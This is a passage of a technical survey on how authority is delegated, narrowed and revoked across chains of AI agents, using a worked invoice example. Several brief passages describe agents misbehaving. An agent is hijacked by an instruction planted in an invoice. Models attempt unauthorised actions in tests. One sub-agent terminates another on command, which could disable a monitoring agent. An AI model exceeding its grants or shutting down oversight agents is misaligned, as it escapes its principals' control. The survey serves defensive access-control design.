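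Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language, to express restrictions such as "a search tool, before noon, for requests from an internal agent". It does not define how to find an agent's public key or where to put the token in an MCP or A2A message, so two companies using Biscuit would still have to agree on these.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds the Agent Identity Protocol on Biscuit to supply the missing parts. An organisation's long-lived agents publish their public keys at a web address, while a short-lived sub-agent uses its key as its name. The first block of an AIP token sets the tools, budget, expiry and maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Every delegation must stay within those limits and include a reason.

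Prakash ran 600 attacks on the protocol, 100 in each of six categories, and AIP rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four categories, including attempts to use a tool outside the grant, but missed delegating too many times and leaving the note on the reason empty. Both break rules that AIP itself introduces, so the comparison is better evidence that AIP enforces its own rules than that ordinary signed tokens are weak. The paper's survey has a similar limitation, because it compares approaches on seven properties that Prakash considers necessary, and only AIP has them all. The survey also treats Token Exchange tokens as having no record of the original chain, even though the `act` field can hold one.

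*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) keeps the ordinary OAuth token format but adds to each child token a hash of its parent, a short string that changes if any part of the parent changes. The last agent in the chain presents all the tokens from the first grant onwards. The service checks every signature and hash, compares each token's permissions with its parent's, and then checks the requested action against the last token.

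The following cases apply Asor's rules to a parent token that permits `invoices.read` for the first quarter only, returns at most 5,000 rows and expires at noon:

| Child token | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `invoices.read`, first quarter, 2,000 rows, expires 11:30 | Valid | Equal or narrower on every point |
| `invoices.read`, first quarter, 5,000 rows, expires noon | Valid | Equal grants are allowed |
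| `invoices.read`, 2,000 rows, expires 11:30 | Invalid | Leaving out the quarter would remove that limit |
| `invoices.*`, first quarter, 2,000 rows, expires 11:30 | Invalid | The wildcard covers more than reading |

Checking whether one restriction lies within another can take some care. Niyikiza's draft rejects a child that replaces "only Q1 or Q2" with "anything except Q3", since that would allow Q4. It can even reject a child for adding a restriction. If the parent allows only the `quarter` argument in a call, a child that adds a condition on `supplier` would permit calls with a second argument, which the parent forbids.

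The data agent in the invoice example works for both the manager and the audit assistant, so it may hold two parent tokens under the same key, one from each. Without the fingerprint, somebody could take a child token made for the report and present it as a descendant of the wider audit grant. The fingerprint prevents this by tying the child to one parent, so each request has to come through a single chain.

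This also helps with the confused deputy problem. Niyikiza proposes that an agent act under the token it received for the task rather than its own standing authority. A planted instruction could then make the agent do only what that token allows. The protection disappears if the data agent also has a company-wide account that the accounting system accepts.

Parent tokens remain usable even when the chain is intact. Neil, a reviewer on the OAuth mailing list, asked what would stop an agent at the end of Niyikiza's chain from replaying an earlier token with wider permissions. To prevent this, Asor's draft names a key in every token and requires the sender to sign each request with that key. A copied parent token is then useless to an agent that has only its own key. But the parent token's rightful holder keeps its full authority after delegating.

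### Keeping the limits in a central policy

The limits of all these tokens are set at creation. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that fixed limits suit agents poorly because an agent can come up with actions nobody listed in advance and because circumstances change while it works. They instead store delegations as relationships in a policy system and check them at each request.

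Ibrahim and Li's method extends relationship-based access control, which follows links between people, groups and resources to decide whether a user may do something. For example, a person might be able to read an invoice because she belongs to the finance department and the invoice is in that department's folder. Ibrahim and Li add agents and delegations to this network of links. When the data agent requests an invoice, the policy system looks for a chain of current delegations from the manager to the data agent. It also checks that the invoice falls within the scope of those delegations and that the manager herself may read it.

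A delegation can have conditions, such as "only from the company network", which the system checks each time the delegation is used. If the manager moves to another department and loses access to the invoices, her agents lose it too, without anyone reissuing a token. The company also keeps its existing access rules, since the delegation layer can only add conditions to them.

The drawback is that the policy system must track every delegation and answer every request. This may be practical within one company, but the charting agent's operator would have to report its own sub-agents to a system run by a customer. Ibrahim and Li give proofs that their layer preserves the underlying rules, but they measured its speed on synthetic policies, so it's unclear how fast it would be on an organisation's own, less tidy ones.

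The approaches differ mainly in who does the narrowing and who can verify it:

| Approach | Who narrows the grant | Who can check the narrowing | Server contact at each hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | Authorization server, if its policy requires it | Authorization server | Yes |
| Macaroons | The agent that delegates | Services with the secret key | No |
| Biscuit and AIP | The agent that delegates | Anyone with the public keys | No |
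| Asor's delegation chain | The agent that delegates | Anyone with the first issuer's public key | No |
| Ibrahim and Li's policies | Policy system | Policy system | Yes, and at each request |

### Is it better to ask a server every time?

Offline narrowing is often presented as the faster option, and Prakash's measurements show that it adds little time or data. On a laptop, checking a token with five delegations took 0.45 milliseconds in Python and 0.75 in Rust. Each delegation added 340–380 bytes, and a token with five stayed under 2.5 kilobytes, below the 8-kilobyte limit that Prakash gives for web request headers. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%.

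Prakash compared AIP with no authentication and did not time a request to the authorization server, so these figures do not measure how much time an agent saves by avoiding that request. The saving may be small, because the language models took nearly all the time and a hypothetical 50-millisecond request would have added less than 2% to the same task. The saving would matter more to an agent that makes many quick tool calls between model responses.

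Availability is a stronger argument for working offline. If every hand-off needs the authorization server, an outage stops all delegation, and a company in another organisation's chain must arrange access to that server in advance. Niyikiza's format lets an agent create a child token offline, and the service that receives it needs only the first issuer's public key to verify it.

The same feature leaves the company without an overview of its agents. Niyikiza notes that the authorization server does not need to store or track the tokens that agents create further down. A security team would have no central list of which agents could currently read invoices. With online issuance, the server receives each request for a new token and can refuse it, for example because the agent has already delegated to ten others.

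Revocation is also simpler online. A server in the path can refuse the next request as soon as someone withdraws the permission, whereas an offline service may keep accepting the token until it downloads a new list of revoked tokens. Most offline designs limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly. The preferred lifetime in AIP, for instance, is less than an hour.

An organisation can combine the two. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft built on Token Exchange, specifies a server that issues narrowed credentials and can revoke whole branches at once. Asor describes that design and his own as two halves of one system. The company could have the server approve the first grant and any payment, and let agents narrow their own read-only tokens offline.

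### The drafts and their status

In October 2025 South warned that chains of agents delegating to other agents lacked clear ways to narrow scope. Several proposals for new formats appeared within the following year, but none is an IETF standard yet. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless its author updates it. The IETF's tracker lists Niyikiza's draft as an individual submission that no part of the IETF has taken up for publication.

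The draft by Liu and colleagues, with contributors from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, expired on 18 September 2026. The drafts by Niyikiza and by Prasad and colleagues expire on 17 December 2026, and Asor's expires on 7 March 2027. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), in a version that expires on 4 March 2027, also proposes a chain of links that narrow permissions. It puts the chain in a web request header and has the service check every link.

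The proposals overlap heavily, and Asor says he hopes to merge his approach with Niyikiza's. A company that adopts one of them now should expect the format to change. Biscuit is more settled as software. Version 6.0.0 came out in June 2025, and libraries exist for several programming languages.

These formats also work only if services check the tokens. Prakash cites a scan by the security firm Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication, so narrowing a token would not restrict access to them.

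### Two agents, one budget

Suppose the manager also lets her assistant spend up to 1,000 euros on credit reports about the suppliers. The assistant splits the list of suppliers between two purchasing agents and gives each a token with a 1,000-euro limit. Both tokens are valid because neither limit exceeds the assistant's own, but together the agents can spend 2,000 euros.

Making each child strictly smaller hardly helps, since two limits of 999 euros still add up to 1,998. Containment compares each child with the parent separately. If B is the manager's budget and bᵢ is the limit of child i, it guarantees

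bᵢ ≤ B for every child i

but the manager needs

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

The gap grows quickly with more levels. If every agent passes its full limit to three others, then after three rounds of delegation the last level has 27 agents that can together spend 27,000 euros.

The token designs leave this problem to other software. Asor's draft limits the length of a chain but not the number of children an agent can have. In AIP, each token has a budget ceiling, but the service does not add up earlier purchases, so even a single agent with a 1,000-euro token could buy two reports at 700 euros each. Prakash leaves total spending to the system that runs the agents. Surapani and colleagues count limiting combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

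The assistant could divide the money, giving one agent 600 euros and the other 400. This keeps the total within the budget as long as each service counts repeated purchases under the same token and the assistant spends nothing itself. The assistant must also avoid signing a third token, because a service checking one chain offline cannot detect the tokens issued to other agents. Dividing the money leaves some unused when the agents' needs don't match their shares. The first agent may run out with two suppliers left to check while the second has 300 euros to spare.

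A central counter avoids the waste. Before each purchase, an agent sends the counter a request to reserve the price, and the counter either subtracts it from the shared balance or rejects the request. The counter has to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise two agents could both read a balance of 1,000 euros and then each spend 700. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a shared history and budget in this way, and note that its guarantee depends on making decisions one at a time.

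Counting centrally brings back the server that offline tokens were meant to avoid, but only for resources that agents use up. The right to read first-quarter invoices is not used up when a second agent reads them, so it needs no counter. A limit of 5,000 rows needs one if it is meant to stop anyone from copying the whole database, because ten agents could each take 5,000 different rows.

### Limits that a token cannot express well

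The manager gave permission for a purpose, a report to the finance director. According to the O'Reilly article, an agent needs one authorisation to read a report in order to summarise it for an executive, and a different one to read the same report in order to send figures to an outside charting service. The accounting system receives the same request for an invoice in both cases.

AIP requires a note giving the reason for a delegation, but it doesn't enforce that purpose. The service checks only that the field is not empty, so it would accept "misc" as well as "report for finance director". Developers can enforce part of a purpose by turning it into conditions on particular tools. For example, a token for the mail tool could permit only the finance director's address, and the mail service could then refuse every other recipient. But the mail service could not use a similar condition to check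 whether the attachment is the report she asked for or a full list of supplier prices.

A model often chooses the conditions. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that select a token's scope by comparing the wording of the task with the available permissions. One of them, CAPMAS, puts the selected scope into macaroons. If the model picks "all invoices" for a first-quarter report, every later agent will receive a valid token within that oversized grant. The signatures prevent anyone from widening the grant but don't correct the original error. Similarly, the signed lists of requirements in Chen and colleagues' experiment preserved the orchestrator's misreadings.

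A model can also grant too few permissions. If the assistant leaves out a permission that the data agent turns out to need, the data agent cannot add it and must request it from further up the chain. South expects agents to produce thousands of authorisation requests, which people may approve by reflex, so developers have a reason to grant broad permissions at the start. Niyikiza sees a similar risk in setting the maximum number of delegations too low, since agents that cannot create a narrower token may reuse the wider one.

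Finally, a narrow token does not restrict what an agent does with data it already holds. Surapani and colleagues separate the delegation graph from a second graph that shows where information came from and where it can go. Attenuation applies only to the delegation graph. In the macaroon example, the charting agent could obtain only dates and amounts, but it could still send them to its own sub-agents without another request to the accounting system.

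## Which agents should lose authority when one permission is withdrawn?

Attenuation limits what each agent receives, but it doesn't determine which agents should lose access when somebody withdraws a grant. When the company withdraws the manager's permission at noon on Tuesday, her assistant has to stop reading invoices. The data agent is a harder case because it also works for the audit assistant, whose permission still stands. Cutting off the data agent would be over-revocation, which means taking authority from agents that should keep it. The opposite error is under-revocation, where agents keep authority they should lose.

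### Recursive revocation in System R

Database designers faced this problem in the 1970s. In System R, an experimental database at IBM, the user who created a table controlled access to it, rather than a central administrator. The creator could grant other users privileges on the table, such as reading or deleting rows, and could allow them to pass those privileges on. The grants therefore formed a graph that began with the creator.

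*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) defines revoking a grant as returning the database to the state it would be in if the grant had never occurred. Suppose Ana creates a table and grants Xu access, and Xu grants it to Yara. If Ana revokes her grant, Yara loses access too, because Xu could not have granted it to her without Ana's grant. But if Xu also has access from an independent source, he keeps it.

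If Yara granted the privilege back to Xu, each of them would seem to have a source after Ana's revocation, so checking whether Xu still holds some other grant is not enough. System R solved this by recording the time of every grant. A grant survived only if the person who made it had an earlier grant that was still in force.

In one of Griffiths and Wade's examples (the names are added here), Xu receives privileges from three people and passes them to Yara:

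| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 15 | Ana gives Xu read and insert |
| 20 | Ben gives Xu read and delete |
| 25 | Xu gives Yara read, insert and delete |
| 30 | Cleo gives Xu read and delete |

At time 35, Ben revokes his grant. Xu keeps all three privileges, because he can still delete rows under Cleo's grant. Yara loses the delete privilege, since Ben was Xu's only source for it at time 25. She keeps read and insert, which Xu already had from Ana.

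*On an Authorization Mechanism* (Fagin, 1978) showed that System R's original mechanism could deny users privileges they should have. If Xu granted Yara the delete privilege again at time 32, the system ignored the duplicate and kept only the earlier time. Yara would then lose the privilege at time 35, even though Cleo's grant supported the repeated grant. Fagin changed the mechanism to record repeated grants separately and proved the new version correct.

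### Eight ways to revoke a permission

Revoking a permission with a cascade also withdraws any permissions the holder passed on, which can do a lot of damage when nobody has done anything wrong. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an employee who changes jobs after a promotion. Revoking her old permissions with a cascade would delete every grant she had made with them, and someone would have to reissue those grants. The paper proposes a revocation without a cascade, which keeps her grants but records the revoker as their grantor. The revoker then appears to have made grants they never chose to make, so the paper suggests informing the revoker or logging who originally made each grant.

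Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the possible schemes by three choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: grants made by the user who loses the permission | Local: they stay in force | Global: they fall unless they have other support |
| Dominance: grants that the same user holds from others | Weak: they stay in force | Strong: they fall if their grantors depend on the revoker |
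| Resilience: how long the revocation lasts | Delete: a new grant can restore access | Negative: a prohibition suspends access until someone lifts it |

Two options for each choice make eight schemes. System R's revocation is a weak global delete. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, explain that the right scheme depends on the reason for revoking. A job change is a reason to leave an employee's grants in place, whereas abuse of a permission is a reason to remove them. (The law has its own rules on when a subagent's authority ends, which a later section covers.)

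### The surviving-path rule

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a preprint, apply the idea of independent sources to AI agents. They treat each grant as an arrow in a delegation graph G. The graph starts from one or more roots, parties whose authority the services accept without a further grant. In the invoice example, the company is the root. An agent has authority as long as an unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a root. When somebody withdraws a grant e, the agents that should lose authority are

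reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that a root can reach, and the backslash means "without". An agent therefore loses authority exactly when every path from a root to it used the withdrawn grant.

To see the rule at work, suppose that the charting agent reads invoices itself, with permission from the data agent. The assistant has also given access to a translation agent, which belongs to a third company. The grants are then:

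- company → manager → assistant → data agent → charting agent
- assistant → translation agent
- company → audit assistant → data agent

Once the company withdraws its grant to the manager, no path leads to her, the assistant or the translation agent. A path through the audit assistant still leads to the data agent and on to the charting agent. Two common shortcuts give different results:

| Agent | Run by | Surviving-path rule | Tree cascade | Company-limited cascade |
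|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The company | Loses authority | Loses authority | Loses authority |
| Data agent | The company | Keeps it | Loses authority | Loses authority |
| Charting agent | Another company | Keeps it | Loses authority | Keeps it |
| Translation agent | Another company | Loses authority | Loses authority | Keeps it |

A tree cascade removes authority from every agent below the withdrawn permission. This is correct if each agent has only one parent, as in the Agent Passport System, another proposal submitted to the IETF. Here it revokes too much, because it doesn't account for the audit assistant's grant.

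A company-limited cascade follows the grants only as far as the company's own agents. It therefore misses the translation agent and still wrongly stops the data agent. Liu and colleagues argue that existing systems often have this limit because each organisation usually administers revocation only for itself. In OAuth, for example, the authorization server that issued a token is also the one that revokes it.

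Finding the right agents takes little computing. A program searches the graph once with the grant and once without it, which took 2.15 milliseconds for 2,000 agents in the prototype. It is harder to convince the translation agent's operator, who can't see the whole graph, that the result is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore supply two kinds of signed evidence:

- for every agent that keeps its authority, a path that survives;
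- for every agent that loses it, a complete list of the grants it had accepted.

Without the complete list, somebody could cut off the data agent by omitting the audit assistant's grant. Checking the evidence for 2,000 agents took about 0.46 seconds. The method does not ensure that news of a revocation reaches the other company promptly, and it cannot handle an operator that signs contradictory records. Zhou and Zhang likewise say that such methods depend on coordinating state between systems.

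The surviving-path rule is more lenient than Griffiths and Wade's rule for System R because it ignores the order of the grants. Suppose the data agent authorised the charting agent at ten o'clock and received the audit assistant's grant at eleven. At ten, the data agent's authority came only from the manager's side, so under System R's rule the charting agent would lose access when that authority was withdrawn at noon. Under the surviving-path rule it keeps access, because a path to it still exists through the audit assistant.

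### Two withdrawals at the same time

Now suppose the company also cancels the audit at noon. The manager's withdrawal alone would leave the data agent a path through the audit assistant, and cancelling the audit alone would leave it a path through the manager, but together they cut off every path. If two programs each handle one withdrawal using the graph from before noon, neither will list the data agent, so combining their lists will still miss it.

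For a set R of withdrawn grants, the correct calculation removes all of them before it looks for paths:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

Handling the withdrawals one after the other also works, provided the second calculation starts from the graph that the first one left.

Liu and colleagues tested this mistake on 39,991 sets of two to four grants to shared agents in randomly generated graphs. Combining separate answers missed at least one agent in 21.25% of cases on average. The graphs contained many shared agents by design, so this figure does not estimate how often companies would make the mistake. The mistake matters most when a company withdraws several grants at once, for example after someone steals a signing key.

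### Tests on agent workflows

The main experiment used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 traces, or records of a run. An agent had more than one parent in 13 of the 25 combinations, and in 8 the sharing crossed between simulated organisations. They then replayed the withdrawal of individual grants and compared the methods:

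| Test | Surviving-path rule | Tree cascade | Company-limited cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right agents revoked, 1,960 withdrawals | 100% | 35.7% | 49.0% |
| Shared agent with another parent preserved, 320 withdrawals | 320 | 0 | Not reported |

The surviving-path rule scored perfectly because the experiment used that rule to define the right answer. The scores show that the software carries out the rule correctly, but not that the rule is the right policy. The repeated runs were deterministic, so the 320 preserved cases probably represent 16 different withdrawals, each replayed 20 times.

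The company-limited cascade missed an agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation, but the percentages depend on workflows that the experimenters chose. In a separate test with random graphs of 2,000 agents, a tree cascade wrongly revoked up to 79.7 agents on average. Liu and colleagues describe these graphs as stress tests, not estimates of how common the problem is.

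They also examined 28 LangGraph applications written by other developers. Of the 47 graphs extracted, 31 had a component with more than one parent, so sharing seems to be common in this kind of software. However, the graphs show which steps can follow others, not who gave whom a permission. Twenty-nine of the 47 graphs contained loops, which the model excludes. None of these tests recorded real revocations, so it is still unknown how often companies withdraw one of several grants, or how often their systems do so incorrectly.

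### Same access now, different answers later

Applying the surviving-path rule requires a record of the individual grants. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a list of who currently has access is not enough.

The permissions in the invoice system could have been granted in two ways. In the first, the company authorises the assistant, which authorises the data agent. In the second, the company also authorises the data agent directly. Both agents can read invoices in either case. A table of who can reach whom through delegation would also be the same, because the company reaches both agents and the assistant reaches the data agent.

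If the company then withdraws the assistant's permission, the data agent must stop in the first history but may continue in the second. A system that kept only the table could not determine which history occurred.

The proof extends this example. Take a company, numbered 0, and three agents, numbered 1 to 3. Permissions pass along a chain:

0 → 1 → 2 → 3

There are three possible shortcuts, 0 → 2, 0 → 3 and 1 → 3. Each may or may not exist, so there are eight possible graphs. In all eight, each party can reach exactly the parties after it in the chain.

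We can test whether 1 → 3 exists by withdrawing the other possible grants to agent 3, from 0 and from 2, and then having agent 3 try to read an invoice, which should succeed only if agent 1 has authorised it directly. The other two shortcuts can be tested the same way, so any two of the eight graphs require different answers after some series of withdrawals. A system that always answers correctly therefore has to distinguish all eight, which takes three bits of memory.

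With N agents below the company, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and each needs one bit. For 100 agents, that is 4,950 bits, compared with 100 bits for a list of who has access. Choi and colleagues prove that the memory needed for each right grows in proportion to N if nobody can revoke a permission, and to N² if someone can.

A full record of every possible grant to 100 agents would take only 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. The practical risk is that a company deletes its old grant records and keeps only the current permissions, because it cannot later calculate which of the two histories occurred.

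A company could reduce the memory by allowing each agent only one grantor at a time, which lowers its growth to N log N. But the data agent could then hold a grant from the manager's assistant or the audit assistant, not both.

The N² result applies whether or not the system deletes grants that have lost their support. If it keeps them, they become dormant and take effect again if the manager regains her permission on Wednesday, whereas someone has to reissue deleted grants. Both policies are workable, but the company should know which one its software follows before it restores anyone's access.

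### Can a language model keep track?

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models can answer such questions. They wrote pairs of histories that led to the same current access. Both histories in a pair were followed by the same revocation and the same question, but the correct answers were opposite. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so a model that always refused would score zero.

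Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received extracts of at most 256 tokens from the list of events and got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When they also received a trusted decision to allow or deny the request, they got 15 or 16 right. Because that decision gave them the answer, the higher scores don't show that the models could work it out themselves.

A short extract can leave out the grant that matters, so the low scores don't prove poor reasoning either. In one test, GPT-5.6 got none of 32 pairs right when the two extracts in each pair were identical. With the full history, it got 30 right.

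In a further test, two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, kept their own notes as events arrived. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its notes and 94 from an exact record of the grants. Gemma answered 61 correctly from its notes and 88 from the exact record. The exact record would have fitted within the size limit for the notes, so lack of space does not explain the difference. Gemma's notes sometimes kept a grant but dropped the earlier grant it depended on. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the instructions described the exact record as complete and warned that the notes might have gaps.

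These tests are small and use artificial cases, but they support keeping the record of grants outside the model and checking each action against it. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 test episodes. All eight went through in the set with no check before execution, and none did in the set that checked actions against a trusted record. Qwen made the same number of attempts in both sets, so the check did not improve its judgement.

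### When one surviving path is not enough

The surviving-path rule assumes that any one grant is sufficient. Suppose an agent may pay suppliers only if the manager and the finance director both approve. In a delegation graph, each approval is an arrow leading to the payment agent. If the manager withdraws her approval, the finance director's arrow remains, so the rule would let the agent keep paying. Liu and colleagues exclude joint approval from their method for this reason.

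Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint, cover it by listing the combinations of approvals that would be enough. If the chief executive can also approve payments alone, the list for a payment might be:

{manager, finance director}, {chief executive}

Each set contains just enough approvals to authorize the payment, so removing any one of them makes that set insufficient. If the manager withdraws her approval, the first set no longer authorizes the payment, which may then go ahead only if the chief executive has approved it. The surviving-path rule corresponds to the special case where every set has one member.

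A surviving grant may also be for a different purpose than the withdrawn one. After noon, the data agent may still read invoices for the audit, but work on the manager's report should stop. If the data agent used the audit assistant's grant to fetch another invoice for the report, the manager's authority would in effect survive its withdrawal, which Zhu and Wang call laundering.

In their design, each piece of work has a record of the approvals it relies on. If one of these is withdrawn, the work can continue only after a new decision moves it to other approvals that are sufficient for the same work. The report could not move to the audit assistant's grant, because that grant covers only the audit. Work handed to another agent needs its own decision, or one that explicitly includes it. (Actions already under way raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

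The charting agent also keeps its access under the surviving-path rule, even though the audit doesn't need charts. Griffiths and Wade noticed the same problem. Ana might give Xu a privilege only so that he can pass it to Yara. If Ben grants Xu the same privilege before Xu passes it on, Ana can no longer take it away from Yara by revoking her own grant. She also can't predict what revoking it would do, because she can't see Xu's other grants.

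Their solution was an optional label. Ana could label her grant, and Xu could pass it on to Yara under the same label. Revoking Ana's grant would then remove Yara's labelled grant regardless of Xu's other grants, unless he had the same labelled grant from an independent source. A label such as "report" could do the same for the charting agent. Liu and colleagues record the resource, the action and any constraints for each grant, so a company could give the report and the audit separate permissions. But if both grants are recorded only as `invoices:read`, they look identical.

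A compromised agent needs a different response. Suppose an instruction planted in a supplier's invoice has taken over the data agent. The company wants to stop the agent even if it still has authority through other delegation paths. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent can be right in such cases, though it removes too much authority when only one grant is being withdrawn.

This case requires a strong revocation under the classification by Hagström and colleagues. The manager couldn't remove the audit assistant's grant in this way, because the assistant's authority doesn't depend on hers. The company could, because every chain starts with the company. It should also use a prohibition, because the audit assistant might otherwise authorise the data agent again without knowing about the attack.

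Bertino and colleagues designed a prohibition that overrides all of a user's existing grants but keeps them on record. The company could therefore block the data agent, repair it and lift the block without asking the audit assistant for a new grant. In their model, however, permissions that the blocked user had already given to others stay in force, so the charting agent would keep its access unless the company blocked it too.

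When those permissions are removed automatically, the result can depend on timing. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, found this problem in the strong global delete defined by Hagström and colleagues. Suppose the company has directly authorised both the data agent and a payroll agent. If the data agent grants the payroll agent the same permission just before the company revokes the data agent's, the payroll agent loses the permission, even though the company also granted it directly. If the company acts first, the payroll agent is unaffected. A compromised agent could therefore make unnecessary grants to healthy agents, so that revoking its permission would shut them down as well. Cramer and Casini redefined the schemes to remove this dependence on timing.

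## Why can actions continue after a permission has been revoked?

Identifying which agents should lose authority doesn't stop them. When the company withdraws the manager's permission at noon, the data agent still holds a token that is valid for another twenty minutes, a sub-agent is following instructions it copied an hour earlier, and the finished report is in the outgoing mail queue. Any of these can lead to an in-flight action, which is one that an agent started or queued under a permission but had not completed when it lost that permission.

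### Tokens that services check themselves

Revoking a token doesn't change its contents, so a service that checks only the token's signature and expiry, without contacting the authorization server, will still accept it after the company revokes it. If the data agent's token expires at 12:20, the accounting system will continue to provide invoices until then.

Checking with the server whether a token is still valid shortens the delay, but services often store the result for a while to save requests. An accounting system that checks a token at 11:59 and stores results for five minutes will accept the token until 12:04, even if it is revoked in the meantime.

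### How delays add up along a chain

The delay can be much longer if agents issue tokens to one another. Let every token last for a time T, and let each agent give the next one a token with a fresh lifetime. Services check only the token they receive, not the ones it came from. At noon the company revokes the assistant's token, and every service refuses that token at once. Just before noon, however, the assistant issued a token to the data agent:

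1. The data agent's token expires at noon + T. Just before it does, the data agent issues one to the charting agent.
2. The charting agent's token expires at noon + 2T. Just before it does, the charting agent issues one to a sub-agent of its own.
3. That sub-agent's token expires at noon + 3T.

With n downstream tokens, the last one can expire as late as noon + nT. If tokens last thirty minutes, a chain of three can keep working until 13:30. If services also accept the revoked token until it expires, the delay can grow by another T, to (n + 1)T. These are calculated worst cases, which assume that agents make each hand-off as late as possible.

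The build-up disappears if no token may expire later than its parent. Write e₀ for the expiry of the revoked token and eₖ for that of the k-th token below it. The rule then gives

eₙ ≤ … ≤ e₂ ≤ e₁ ≤ e₀

so every token in the chain has expired by e₀, which is at most T after noon, however long the chain is. Asor's token format already requires this. The drawback is that an agent which receives its token late in the parent's lifetime gets only a few minutes, and a long task needs a new token from the top of the chain. That renewal is also when the company can refuse.

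An agent that also holds a refresh token escapes this limit until somebody revokes the refresh token too.

### Telling services about a revocation

RFC 7009 is the OAuth standard for revoking tokens. A program asks the authorization server to invalidate a token, for example because the user has logged out, and the server checks that the token belongs to that program. When a program revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens. When a program revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid.

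RFC 7009 covers the exchange between the program and the authorization server, but does not define how the revocation reaches the accounting system. A successful reply confirms that the server has invalidated the token, but a service that checks tokens locally may continue to accept it.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), from the OpenID Foundation, addresses this gap by letting systems send each other signed notices when something about a user or session changes. At noon, the company's login system could notify the accounting system that the manager's session had ended. The accounting system would have to subscribe to the notices, match this one to the tokens it has been accepting, and decide what to do. Matching may fail with agents, since a notice about the manager doesn't obviously apply to a token that names only the data agent.

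Short token lifetimes limit how long an agent can keep acting after a revocation, even without revocation notices, but they create more work for the authorization server. Over an eight-hour day, 100 agents make 1,600 token requests if each token lasts thirty minutes and 9,600 if each lasts five. With five-minute tokens, an outage of the authorization server would also stop every agent within five minutes.

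### Instructions copied before a change

A sub-agent can also go on following an instruction that its parent has dropped. Cai and colleagues point out that a sub-agent's memory is a snapshot of its parent's memory, taken when the sub-agent is created. If the assistant creates a sub-agent at 11:00 and the manager tells the assistant at 11:50 to leave one supplier out of the report, the sub-agent doesn't learn of the change. Removing a planted instruction from the parent's memory likewise leaves the sub-agent's copy in place. The problem exists in Hermes and Agent Zero as well as in OpenClaw.

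Cai and colleagues had OpenClaw's main agent read a shared file containing the word "SAFE". A sub-agent then changed the word to "COMPROMISED", but the main agent still recorded the file as verified. The experiment confirms that agents can act on outdated information, but no permission was revoked, so it is only indirect evidence about what a sub-agent does after a revocation.

Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of changes whose entries can never be removed. Before using an item it copied earlier, an agent checks that the log has no entry withdrawing that item since it was copied. A language model responsible for this check may skip it, so Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself rejects any action based on an outdated item.

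### Jobs and payments that a service has already accepted

A mail service may check an assistant's permission when a report joins the queue and not check again before sending it. In that case, revoking the assistant's token after the check won't stop the report from being sent.

A two-stage payment works the same way. Suppose the assistant orders a credit report at 11:58, and the payment service reserves the price. A few minutes later, the service completes the payment from its own record of the reservation, without checking the token again. Zhu and Wang call the last point at which a service makes an authorisation decision the commitment. Everything after it, such as delivery or settlement, can proceed without further authorisation. If the mail service made that decision just before sending, it could stop the report.

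Their list of things that can carry authority past a revocation also includes timers, scheduled jobs, automatic retries and webhooks, which are calls that one service makes to another when something happens. A company that wants to know whether the manager's task has stopped may therefore be looking at the wrong signals:

| What the company observes | What it establishes | What can still happen |
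|---|---|---|
| A reply that confirms cancellation | A service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Underlying work, sub-agents' work and prepared transactions can complete |
| The assistant's process has ended | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, queued jobs and copied credentials remain usable |
| The authorization server has revoked the token | The server no longer treats that token as valid | Derived tokens, cached decisions and accepted jobs remain in effect |

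All three can be true at once while the report is still on its way out.

### Why cancellation is only a request

When the assistant cancels a task it gave another agent, the protocol passes on the request but does not ensure that the work stops. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP treats cancelling a long-running task as a status change that takes effect eventually, and A2A specifies an attempt to cancel.

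A stronger promise would be impossible to keep, because what cancelling can achieve depends on how far the task has got. An agent can usually discard a task it hasn't accepted yet. Once it has accepted one, it may have queued a job that survives a restart, and once work is under way, it may have given credentials to other agents. If the task is nearly finished, the final step may happen before the cancellation takes effect. The charting agent can truthfully confirm a cancellation while one of its sub-agents is still drawing the chart.

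Stopping another agent's work also needs its own permission check. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw's main agent created two sub-agents. One reported the price of Bitcoin every half hour, and the other updated the price every ten seconds. When the experimenters told the first to terminate the second, it complied, although neither had authority over the other. An attacker could use such a command to shut down an agent that monitors the others.

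### Stop controls in six frameworks

Stopping work should be easier inside one framework than at another company. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested how six open-source frameworks stop work. The test programs contained no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. Each program logged an action when it would take effect in the outside world, for instance when the program handed an email over for delivery. Khan defined in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate environments.

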